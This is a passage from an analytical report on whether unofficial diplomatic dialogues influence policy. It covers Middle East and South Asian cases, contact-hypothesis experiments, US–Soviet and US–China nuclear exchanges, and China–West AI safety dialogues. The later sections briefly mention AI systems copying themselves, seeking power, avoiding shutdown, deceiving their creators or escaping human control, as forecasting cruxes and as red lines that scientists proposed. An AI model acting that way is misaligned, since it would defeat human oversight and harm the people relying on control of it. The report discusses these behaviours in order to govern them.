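The Oslo years lasted about seven years and the last period about four, so the yearly number of elite projects fell by roughly half once the uprising began, while the number for ordinary citizens doubled. Projects designed to produce a proposal for negotiators fell from 28 to 9. Organisers apparently wrote proposals while official talks were under way and turned to the public when the talks ended. The people behind the Geneva Initiative, an unofficial plan for a final peace, first sought support from officials and later campaigned for it among the public. This pattern suggests that elite dialogues depended on official talks more than official talks depended on them. The list does not measure results, though, and the busiest years for dialogue were also the years of a peace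 process that failed.

The organisers had no common view of how their ideas would reach negotiators. One recommended inviting only elites, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third relied on journalists. Most chose participants with great care, but nearly half worried about always meeting the "usual suspects", who already favoured compromise.

Çuhadar and Dayton concluded that choosing influential participants was not enough. Briefing the official mediators and getting participants into the negotiating teams as advisers seemed to work better. One Israeli organisation passed the results of its dialogue on the future of Jerusalem to the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, and the mediators tried some of the ideas in the negotiations. This is an unusually direct case of transfer, but the summit still failed. The transfer also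 depended on a mediator whom both sides accepted, which India and Pakistan lacked.

*Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Cuhadar, 2009) is the most careful comparison. It covers four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives, some on water and some on Jerusalem. Because all four belonged to the same conflict, differences between conflicts cannot explain why one did better than another. The initiatives worked mostly through influential people and, like the dialogues in other studies, helped the negotiating process more than they shaped its outcome.

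Cuhadar found one case in which an initiative influenced the outcome. Its organisers had pursued transfer effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will for an agreement. Because all three conditions were present, it is unclear which mattered most. But it is hard to see how the organisers could have succeeded without the last two, which they did not control.

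Cuhadar also identified an obstacle called asymmetrical transfer, in which the people or ideas from a dialogue reach the negotiators on only one side. The other side then sees a compromise that took months to work out as one more demand from its opponent. An organiser with excellent access to one government may therefore achieve less than one with moderate access to both.

Broader comparisons tend to be more favourable, partly because of how researchers choose the cases. Ronald Fisher compared nine violent conflicts in which organisers had held problem-solving workshops, and concluded that the workshops often helped. But Fisher and colleagues describe these cases as well regarded in their 2023 review. Studying only well-regarded dialogues can show how they succeeded, but not how often dialogues succeed or whether the failures had the same features.

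Fisher and colleagues report that the single-case studies, which make up most of the evidence, credit workshops with useful but modest contributions, such as drawing maps, identifying experts for negotiators to call on, and helping negotiators see where the other side might be flexible. They also found it too simple to assume, as is common, that participants closer to decision makers have more influence, because a dialogue's timing and coordination with officials also mattered.

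The US Institute of Peace paid for much of this comparative work. It published Fisher and colleagues' review, gave Çuhadar and Dayton a grant, and commissioned an earlier review of more than 100 dialogues that it had funded. The institute had an interest in showing that dialogues work, so the researchers' criticisms are more credible than their praise.

### Official and unofficial mediation in the statistics

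Statistical studies can cover many more conflicts than a case comparison, but in less detail. In *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, Tobias Böhmelt (2010) compared official mediation, unofficial mediation and combinations of the two. Official mediation did better than unofficial mediation, and the combination did best. This fits the case evidence, in which unofficial work mattered most when officials were already talking.

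The result does not show that adding unofficial talks to official ones makes an agreement more likely. Governments that are ready to settle tend to accept official mediators and let their citizens attend workshops, so their conflicts would be more likely to end even if the workshops were useless. The bias can also make unofficial mediators look less effective than they are, because they often go where diplomats cannot, to conflicts that are unusually hard to end. Researchers can adjust for measurable features, such as the number of deaths or the length of a war, but they can't easily measure how much a leader wants a deal, which according to the sceptical theory decides whether there is an agreement.

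Wartime mediation also has different aims from most Track II dialogues. Mediators try to end fighting, and researchers can usually see whether it ended. Participants in a security dialogue may hope for a hotline or a slightly better understanding of a rival's doctrine, and few datasets record either.

A direct statistical test of whether dialogue works would be difficult. Suppose that two rival states agree on a confidence-building measure in 5 per cent of years without a dialogue and in 10 per cent of years with one. Doubling the rate of agreement would be a large effect, but to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 430 years of relations with dialogue and another 430 without. India and Pakistan have been independent rivals for only 79 years. Combining many pairs of states would provide enough years, but the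 pairs would differ in many other ways, and relations between two states in one year are closely tied to their relations in the next.

### Randomised trials of contact between hostile groups

Randomised trials avoid self-selection by choosing participants at random, so that participants and non-participants are alike at the start. The trials closest to Track II test the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954: contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice if people meet as equals, work towards a common goal and have the support of the authorities.

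In *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren (2018) ran an experiment on this question in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of deadly riots between Christians and Muslims. They recruited 849 young men and offered some of them a free sixteen-week computer course, randomly assigning each student to a class of his own religion or a mixed one. They said nothing about peace, so the students had less reason to give the answers the organisers might want.

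After the course, students from mixed classes were about as prejudiced as the others, but they discriminated less against members of the other religion in games played for real money. Much of the gap arose because men in the single-religion classes had come to discriminate more than men who took no course. Spending sixteen weeks with one's own side seems to have strengthened loyalty to it. Fisher and colleagues similarly warn, based on the research, that bringing two groups together may also strengthen the bonds within each. This warning applies to dialogues where national delegations travel, eat and prepare together before they meet their counterparts.

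In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Salma Mousa (2020) randomly assigned Christian amateur footballers whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Those with Muslim teammates were about 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. Six months later they were about 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. But they were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in Muslim-dominated Mosul or to attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes towards Muslims in general did not change consistently.

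Participants in Track II could easily follow the same pattern. An Indian general may come to trust the Pakistani general with whom he has spent ten weekends but still distrust the Pakistani army, and his opinion of the army is what matters for policy.

The effect of contact also depends on whether people cooperate or compete. In *Types of Contact*, Matt Lowe (2021) recruited 1,261 young Indian men and organised cricket leagues in which men from different castes played as teammates or opponents. Playing on the same team led to more friendships across castes and less favouritism towards a man's own caste. Playing against other castes generally led to fewer cross-caste friendships. The mixed working groups at the University of California's Middle East workshops were closer to shared teams, while the Neemrana meetings, with their united national positions, were closer to a match between opponents.

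In *The Power of Being Heard* (2012), Emile Bruneau and Rebecca Saxe compared the effects of speaking and listening in short, structured exchanges between Israelis and Palestinians. Palestinians' attitudes towards Israelis improved more when they described their own situation and an Israeli listened, while Israelis' attitudes towards Palestinians improved more when they did the listening. The weaker party apparently gained more from being heard, and the stronger party from listening. These changes were immediate, so the experiment is better evidence on how to run a meeting than on how much of its effect remains a year later.

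The best-known evidence that effects can last comes from Sri Lanka. In *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage (2005) followed up students from the country's main ethnic groups a year after a four-day workshop. Participants felt more empathy for the other groups than similar students who had not attended, and gave more money to help poor children from those groups. Attendance was not randomly assigned, but one comparison group consisted of students the programme had nominated but could not take because of budget cuts. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. Full-scale war resumed in 2006, which a student workshop could not have been expected to prevent.

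Findings elsewhere differ on how long such changes last. Fisher and colleagues report that some participants lost their more positive views after going home, especially where the conflict continued. They also note that researchers had seldom used randomised trials, and that even where trust had clearly risen, as after one dialogue between Georgians and Abkhaz, nobody knew why.

In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green found only 27 studies of contact between groups that randomly assigned participants and measured the results at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 65th percentile of tolerance. The effect was much weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice. None of the studies tested whether contact reduces racial or ethnic prejudice among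 people over 25, and most members of a security dialogue are at least twice that age.

### Experiments in arguing about AI risk

Trials of contact between groups measure prejudice and cooperation. AI dialogues also require participants to agree on how dangerous a technology is, and two projects have tested whether long, structured discussion produces such agreement. The participants in both were forecasters and experts who were not representing rival states.

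*Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. About half were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. They debated for months, with money at stake for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, a gap that the discussion had done little to close.

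Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues followed this with *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), in which eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the sources of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, each close to where it had started. The researchers also looked for cruxes, events by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but even that would have closed only a small part of the gap.

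Neither project had a control group, and AI has advanced so far since then that the probabilities are out of date. The lack of movement is still informative because these participants had time, incentives to be right, a common language and no government to please. Few cross-bloc dialogues offer all of these conditions. If these participants could not agree on the size of the danger, rival delegations meeting for two days are unlikely to.

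However, agreement on the size of a danger may not be necessary. Two people who put the risk of a house fire at 1 per cent and 20 per cent can both want a smoke alarm. The search for cruxes produced a list of observations that both groups agreed would be alarming. American and Chinese experts could draw up a similar list of warning signs without agreeing on how likely each one was.

### The untested step from participants to policy

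None of these trials recruited serving or retired security officials, and none measured whether a government changed its policy. Their subjects were mostly students, young men and amateur sportsmen. The trials offer evidence on the first step of the influence theory, in which participants change, and almost none on the later steps.

Security elites may not react very differently from other people. Joshua Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the general public, and found that the two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume. But these were mostly survey experiments, in which people read a short text and answered questions. They did not test what happens when an official returns to a ministry where colleagues distrust anyone who has become friendly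 with the other side.

A trial with security experts would be possible but large. An organiser who had twice as many suitable candidates as seats could draw lots, then ask everyone the same questions before the dialogue and a year afterwards. To detect an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, the organiser would need about 100 people who attended and 100 who did not. Fisher and colleagues give 15 to 20 as the typical size of a Track II dialogue, so the trial would need at least five dialogues run to a common design. It would need more in practice, because people in the same room influence one another and so provide less independent evidence. Organisers would also have to give up some control over who attends, which they regard as their most important decision.

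Researchers could test more cheaply whether a dialogue's report changes what officials do. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Brazil with a different kind of advice, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). They told a randomly chosen group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely than the others to start using the letters. An organiser could send a dialogue's proposal to randomly chosen legislators or officials and see whether they asked more questions about it or raised it with a minister.

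The Brazilian result supports the view that officials sometimes fail to act because nobody has told them about a good idea. But a tax reminder is cheap, a mayor can introduce one alone, and no rival can exploit it. A hotline or advance notice of missile tests is fairly similar, except that the other government has to agree. Limits on the development of a powerful AI model would be expensive, and a government that adopted them could lose ground to a rival that did not.

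## Case evidence from US–Soviet and US–China nuclear dialogues

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had to decide whether to build defences against nuclear missiles, and a country that held back alone risked falling behind. Their scientists were already meeting unofficially, and American and Chinese scientists began to do so in the following decades. These meetings resemble the AI dialogues more closely than the South Asian or Middle Eastern ones do, because they brought together scientists from rival great powers who knew the technology first-hand.

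Two series of US–Soviet meetings became models for later organisers. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957, gathered eminent scientists to discuss nuclear weapons. The Dartmouth Conference, the model for Neemrana, brought together well-connected private citizens for more than thirty years. Slim credits such meetings with breakthroughs that led to successful arms control negotiations. That claim is too general to test, but the claim that Pugwash helped bring about the treaty limiting missile defences is specific enough to investigate.

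### Pugwash and missile defences

By the early 1960s some American scientists thought missile defences would make both countries less safe. A country could overwhelm its rival's defences by building more missiles, usually for less than the defences cost, so defences on each side would speed up the other's build-up. They would also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 1,000 warheads and that a surprise attack could destroy 800 of the other's. The remaining 200 would still devastate the attacker, which is a strong reason not to attack. If the attacker also has defences that can stop 200 warheads, it can hope to escape retaliation. Both sides can work this out, so in a crisis both have a reason to fire first.

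The Soviet government had already begun building defences around Moscow. Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation in later strategic arms talks, sums up the government's view as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral" in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021).

The main case that Pugwash changed this view comes from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* (2022) examines his claims one by one. The evidence that American scientists persuaded Soviet ones is strong. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the argument against missile defences. Later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic, and two American scientists who had met him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind. The Americans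 had already worked out the argument at home before they brought it to the dialogue.

It is harder to show that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders, because there is hardly any record of what the scientists told them. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel credits Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, with helping to persuade their government. Both were senior enough to reach the leadership. In 1967 a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defences at a Pugwash conference, and political leaders noticed. Jeremy Stone, an American mathematician, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*.

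Soviet leaders also had an official source for the idea. Over lunch on 16 January 1964, William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries could give up large missile defences, which he thought would cost at least $15–20 billion. Nazarkin traces the treaty to this conversation and the official consultations that followed, and does not credit the scientists with any role.

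The US and Soviet governments announced in July 1968 that they would negotiate. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev recalls that at first the Americans mainly wanted to limit defences and the Soviets offensive weapons, and that they did not agree to pursue both until May 1971. According to American accounts, Soviet negotiators were by then pressing for a treaty on defences alone. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two defended sites, which the two governments cut to one in 1974.

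Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted some arms agreement to improve relations with Washington. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* treats two explanations of his decision to limit missile defences as about equally likely. One is that his technical advisers had all given up on such defences, so he lost little by limiting them and would have done so without the scientists' warning that they were dangerous. The other is that some advisers were still hopeful, and the warning persuaded him. Even on this sympathetic reading, the chance that the scientists made the difference is at most about half, and it is lower if officials like Foster would have delivered the same warning.

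Participants made the largest claims for Pugwash's influence. In 1972 Millionshchikov listed at least six agreements that he thought had grown out of Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty and the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, writes that most historians credit the 1963 treaty to John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, whose views of the Cold War had changed since the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. Wang thinks the scientists still helped by clarifying how to monitor a ban. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, describe Pugwash as one of many groups pressing governments at once on what Evangelista called the "crowded stage" of the Cold War.

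### Seismometers near the test sites

Disputes over verification had helped keep underground tests legal in 1963. American opponents of a full ban said the Soviets could cut an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of 300 if they set off the bomb in a huge, deep cavern. Soviet leaders distrusted American demands for inspections on their territory. On 6 August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same, but President Reagan was not interested.

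That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, proposed a similar plan at a workshop in Moscow. His group and the Soviet Academy would jointly run seismic stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and the American one in Nevada. Velikhov needed permission for this plan, which he sought over a weekend before signing the agreement.

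American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their instruments on 9 July 1986 and began setting up three stations. They put the permanent seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and chose models that could record higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally use, because those frequencies can reveal a small test that an earthquake would otherwise hide. Recordings from a Norwegian station in 1979 show a distant earthquake between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a Soviet test of only half a kiloton stands out sharply between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. The teams also set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried vibrations, which seismologists need to know to estimate an explosion's size. In 1988 Soviet seismologists went to Nevada.

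The Soviet test halt began eleven months before the instruments arrived, so the project did not cause it. The project's clearest effect was probably in Washington. According to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, the Soviet openness had a "dramatic impact" on the House of Representatives. In August 1986 the House voted to suspend American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. The three physicists were describing efforts they took part in, and the vote may have owed as much to the halt as to the openness. The Senate took another six years to agree, and the Soviet Union no longer existed when a moratorium became law in October 1992, so the project does less to explain the end of American testing than the House vote.

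Velikhov used the same approach on a suspected treaty violation. In 1987 he arranged for an American delegation, including three members of the House, to visit a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the US government said broke the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that its wavelength was too long for directing a missile battle and that it was an early-warning radar. It still broke the treaty, which allowed early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards. Two years later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and demolition began.

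The best-documented transfer of an idea came at an October 1991 workshop in Washington that Cochran and von Hippel helped organise. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that his country dilute the highly enriched uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Neff published the proposal in the New York Times that month. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons, from roughly 20,000 warheads, and earned about $17 billion. Both governments had strong motives, since Moscow needed money and Washington feared that desperate workers would sell the uranium. But those motives do not explain why they chose this scheme, which Neff had proposed publicly and to Mikhailov in person.

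### Exchanges between weapons laboratories

At a Washington banquet in January 1979, the physicist Wang Ganchang, a leader of the work on China's first atomic bomb, asked Harold Agnew, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, what his interests were. Agnew, who did not know whom he was talking to, answered, "Defense science." *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts the exchange.

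A regular dialogue on arms control began in May 1988, when Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky met Chinese scientists in Beijing on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. Wang thinks the dialogue may have helped persuade China to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and sign the test ban treaty in 1996. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) instead credits American diplomacy with persuading China to support non-proliferation, and nobody has yet separated the two influences.

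In July 1994 the State Department asked the Energy Department to connect the three American weapons laboratories with their Chinese counterparts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), written by the manager of the China work at one of the laboratories, describes the exchange as unofficial, though officials on both sides supervised it closely. Its main project was a demonstration near Beijing, planned for July 1998, of how to guard and track nuclear material. The Chinese provided the storage room, the nuclear material and the measuring equipment, and the Americans provided sensors, alarm displays and accounting software.

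The exchange also gave Americans access to people they could not otherwise meet. Eighteen scientists from China's main weapons laboratory attended a workshop on export controls in August 1997. The US embassy called the event its "only inroad" into the military side of the Chinese nuclear programme. China issued new nuclear export rules the same week, too soon for the workshop to have caused them.

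Spying allegations ended the exchange. In April 1999 the director of central intelligence reported that Chinese espionage had "probably accelerated" China's weapons programme (Congressional Research Service, 2000). In May a House committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other American warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The suspected W88 leak dated from the 1980s, before the exchange began. The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

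The Cox committee suggested that contacts between the laboratories had been uncontrolled. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) rejects this and says that elaborate controls were in place from the start and that the benefits were only beginning when the programme stopped. The laboratory was defending its own conduct, but the Arms Control Association reported that the committee's critics included some of its own members. Hecker, who led Los Alamos during the exchanges, thinks the story of "grand theft" underrates China's own scientists.

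The accusation was enough to stop the work, whether or not any secret had passed through the exchange. Fifteen years later, resuming it was still a sensitive subject, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Narrower cooperation did return. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Hecker and Brandt, 2026) describes joint work between 2014 and 2020, and a nuclear security centre opened near Beijing in 2016.

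### Fifteen years of strategic nuclear talks

From 2004 to 2019 American and Chinese experts, officers and officials met about twice a year, usually in Beijing and Hawaii, for a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear strategy. A Pentagon agency paid for almost all of it, and the Chinese hosts were institutes with ties to the army and the foreign ministry. Some 80 people attended one Beijing round (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2019, *11th China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue*). *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) is the fullest account, written by two American participants, one of them a co-organiser.

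The American and Chinese sides spent four or five years agreeing on what basic words meant. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they were alarmed when Americans spoke of strengthening it. Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which neither side has reason to use nuclear weapons or race to build more. The Chinese took it to cover the whole relationship, including whether Washington would accept China's rise.

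In time, the American participants learned things they could not have learned from published sources. Officers from China's nuclear missile force stayed away at first, then sat silently against the back wall, and eventually presented papers at the table. Chinese participants began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, concluded while the talks were still going on that they were worth continuing but that nobody should expect too much from them.

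The American sponsors mainly aimed to prepare for official talks, but they failed. A presidential summit in 2006 produced a commitment to an official dialogue, but the commitment was not kept. After Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in California in 2013, several Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks, and the organisers were ready to draft an agenda. Beijing still refused. One Chinese expert said this was because Beijing "was not listening to us".

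Chinese participants eventually argued that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. The dialogue had become a substitute for the official talks it was supposed to bring about. It let a government that did not want to negotiate show that it was talking, and the Americans made this easier by continuing to attend. For years they threatened to stop funding the dialogue unless Beijing agreed to official talks, but the threat did not work.

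The Chinese side failed to host the meetings due in Beijing in 2018 and 2019. No Chinese missile force officers attended the May 2019 meeting in Hawaii, perhaps because of American sanctions or visa problems, and the Chinese delegations had become more junior. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) reports that the American sponsor suspended the dialogue and that such talks lost much of their funding. American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in November 2023, but Beijing suspended them the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

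Santoro considers the dialogue's real impact impossible to determine, but the participants' assurances are easier to judge. The Chinese side said that Beijing would not seek nuclear parity with the United States and that fears of a sprint towards it were unfounded. In 2021 researchers found more than 100 new missile silos under construction in western China. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads, up from fewer than 300 when the dialogue ended, and on course for 1,000 by 2030. That is still far from parity, so the participants may have been sincere and even right. But their assurances gave the Americans little warning of the buildup, as one would expect from Aumann's argument about cheap talk.

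### How these cases differ from the regional ones

The nuclear scientists could sometimes settle an argument by measurement, which participants in the regional dialogues, apart from the Middle Eastern seismologists, could seldom do. American negotiators had refused to limit nuclear cruise missiles at sea, saying that nobody could tell them from conventional ones without intrusive inspection. On 5 July 1989 Soviet and American scientists tested this claim on the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser carrying a nuclear-armed missile. A neutron detector on a helicopter picked up the warhead from as far as 70 metres away. Even so, the strategic arms treaty of 1991 did not limit these missiles.

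Showing scientists the evidence does not help much when their government has already settled its policy. In December 1989, at American invitation, eight leading Soviet scientists visited two laboratories working on space-based missile defences. Nazarkin, who went along to repeat the official position, could see how interested they were, but the visit did not change Soviet policy. Scientists who represent governments may disagree even on technical questions. In 1959, Panofsky led the American team in official talks on detecting nuclear tests in space. He found that the Soviet scientists always thought verification was easier than the Americans did, which was the view their government favoured.

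The Soviet scientists of the 1980s also had a leader who acted on their ideas quickly. Velikhov had travelled with Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took power, and became a close adviser. Professional diplomats could wait much longer. In February 1986 Nazarkin suggested to Shevardnadze that Moscow drop its demand for a legal link between cuts in strategic weapons and limits on missile defences, but Moscow did not do so until September 1989. That was a harder question than where to put seismometers, but the difference suggests that a friend of the leader outside government could achieve more than an ambassador. No participant in the US–China dialogue seems to have had that kind of access to Xi.

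Participants in the regional dialogues risked being called traitors for meeting the enemy, but nuclear scientists also knew real secrets, and the measurements they used to prove a point could double as intelligence. In 1996 the American laboratories proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mining explosions in both countries. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been. American visitors had already been collecting that kind of information. Agnew had toured the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, picked up rock cores from the tunnels and given them to colleagues at Los Alamos. According to The Foreign Service Journal, what such visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of China's weapons more precisely.

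## What AI dialogues between China and the West have produced

Chinese and Western experts discuss AI in the two formats their predecessors used to discuss nuclear weapons. Scientists hold conferences modeled on Pugwash and publish joint statements, while retired officers and former officials meet privately and publish little.

By about the spring of 2024, China and Western countries had held eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI since 2022, two of them on the safety of frontier AI. Concordia AI's later count, which Kimmel reported in September 2026, was twelve. The earlier figure includes Track 1.5, so the two counts are not quite comparable, but talks on AI safety have clearly multiplied. The counts measure only activity, and Concordia takes part in the dialogues it counts. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed one of the joint statements.

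The best-documented dialogues are these:

| Dialogue | Dates | Participants | Subject | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University | Since about 2019 | Former officials, security and technology experts | AI in national security | Glossary of terms, commentaries |
| Military talks that met in Thailand in May 2024 | AI on the agenda since about 2018 | Retired officers, former officials | Autonomous weapons, testing, accidents | Draft testing standards |
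| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Since October 2023 | AI scientists, governance experts, some company staff | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Five joint statements |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | Met in Beijing, October 2025 | Former officials and experts | Digital economy | Consensus agreement |
| CSIS | Active in 2026 | Policy specialists | Economics, including AI | Knowledge of each side's positions |

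Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, also convenes talks between American and Chinese AI experts, according to a biographical note in Singer and Munga (2026).

### Talks on military AI

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in neutral countries, with private funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published just before the first official US–China talks on AI in May 2024, lists the points they had agreed on. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the rules that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and keep civilian harm proportionate. Humans should oversee or control such weapons and must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The points about law add little to existing commitments, since both governments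 already accepted those rules for other weapons. The nuclear point is more specific, and Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle that November.

At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six entries of a glossary, including "autonomy", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published and did not try to write shared ones. This is a modest product for five years of meetings, but the nuclear strategists had needed about as long to agree on what "deterrence" meant. A list of differences is also harder to misuse than a definition that each side reads in its own way.

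Ryan Hass, who takes part in the dialogue for Brookings, described progress over seven years as "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. That may be accurate, but it makes the dialogue hard to judge, because a supporter can describe any unproductive year as the pause before an advance.

The US-China Track II talks in Thailand took place within days of the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with Jack Shanahan and another former senior official, who spoke anonymously. Shanahan recalled that the two sides had misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. An American would say "system" where the Chinese term translated as "platform".

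The group then used role play to test how far general principles would help in a crisis. In one exercise, an AI weapon from one of two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, hit the other's aircraft and killed the pilot. The country that fired said the algorithm had made a mistake. The participants quickly saw that neither Washington nor Beijing would believe this explanation in a real incident unless the country responsible could show how carefully it had tested the weapon. According to the anonymous official, the exercise persuaded the Chinese participants that they had to discuss details.

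The group therefore drafted standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators in, so each government would struggle to convince the other that it had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of use until it had fixed the fault. This is the closest any of the AI dialogues has come to designing a confidence-building measure like those between India and Pakistan. The scenario is realistic, as Pakistan's suspicions after India's accidental missile launch in 2022 showed.

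Discussing details also exposed disagreements. During a session on acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a 75 per cent safety level. The Americans objected that this allowed a one-in-four chance of an accident, and the Chinese official asked whether that meant one dead American. The former official who told the story thought the Chinese official might have been joking.

### Five statements by scientists

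Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Bengio is at the University of Montreal and Russell is at Berkeley. Yao and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, are at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, takes no money from companies that develop AI models, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement.

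| Meeting | Main dangers | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that copies itself, seeks power or deceives; help with weapons; cyberattacks | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control, malicious use | International body, proof of safety by developers, research funds |
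| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception, escape from human control | Compulsory testing, verifiable red lines |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Testing before release, controls on access, screening of DNA orders |

The Beijing red lines were the first concrete proposal. According to the wording quoted by Silicon UK, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, and none should "unduly increase its power and influence". None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss. No system should be able to mislead its creators about whether it might cross one of the other lines. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are vague enough that a developer and a regulator could both accept the line on weapons and still disagree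 about whether a particular model had crossed it.

Six months later in Venice, the scientists recommended that governments set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited tests. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the design has a low probability of causing harm, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. An international body would bring national safety authorities together and might eventually penalise countries that did not comply, for instance by restricting their access to markets. Research funds would grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. Gardels prints the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

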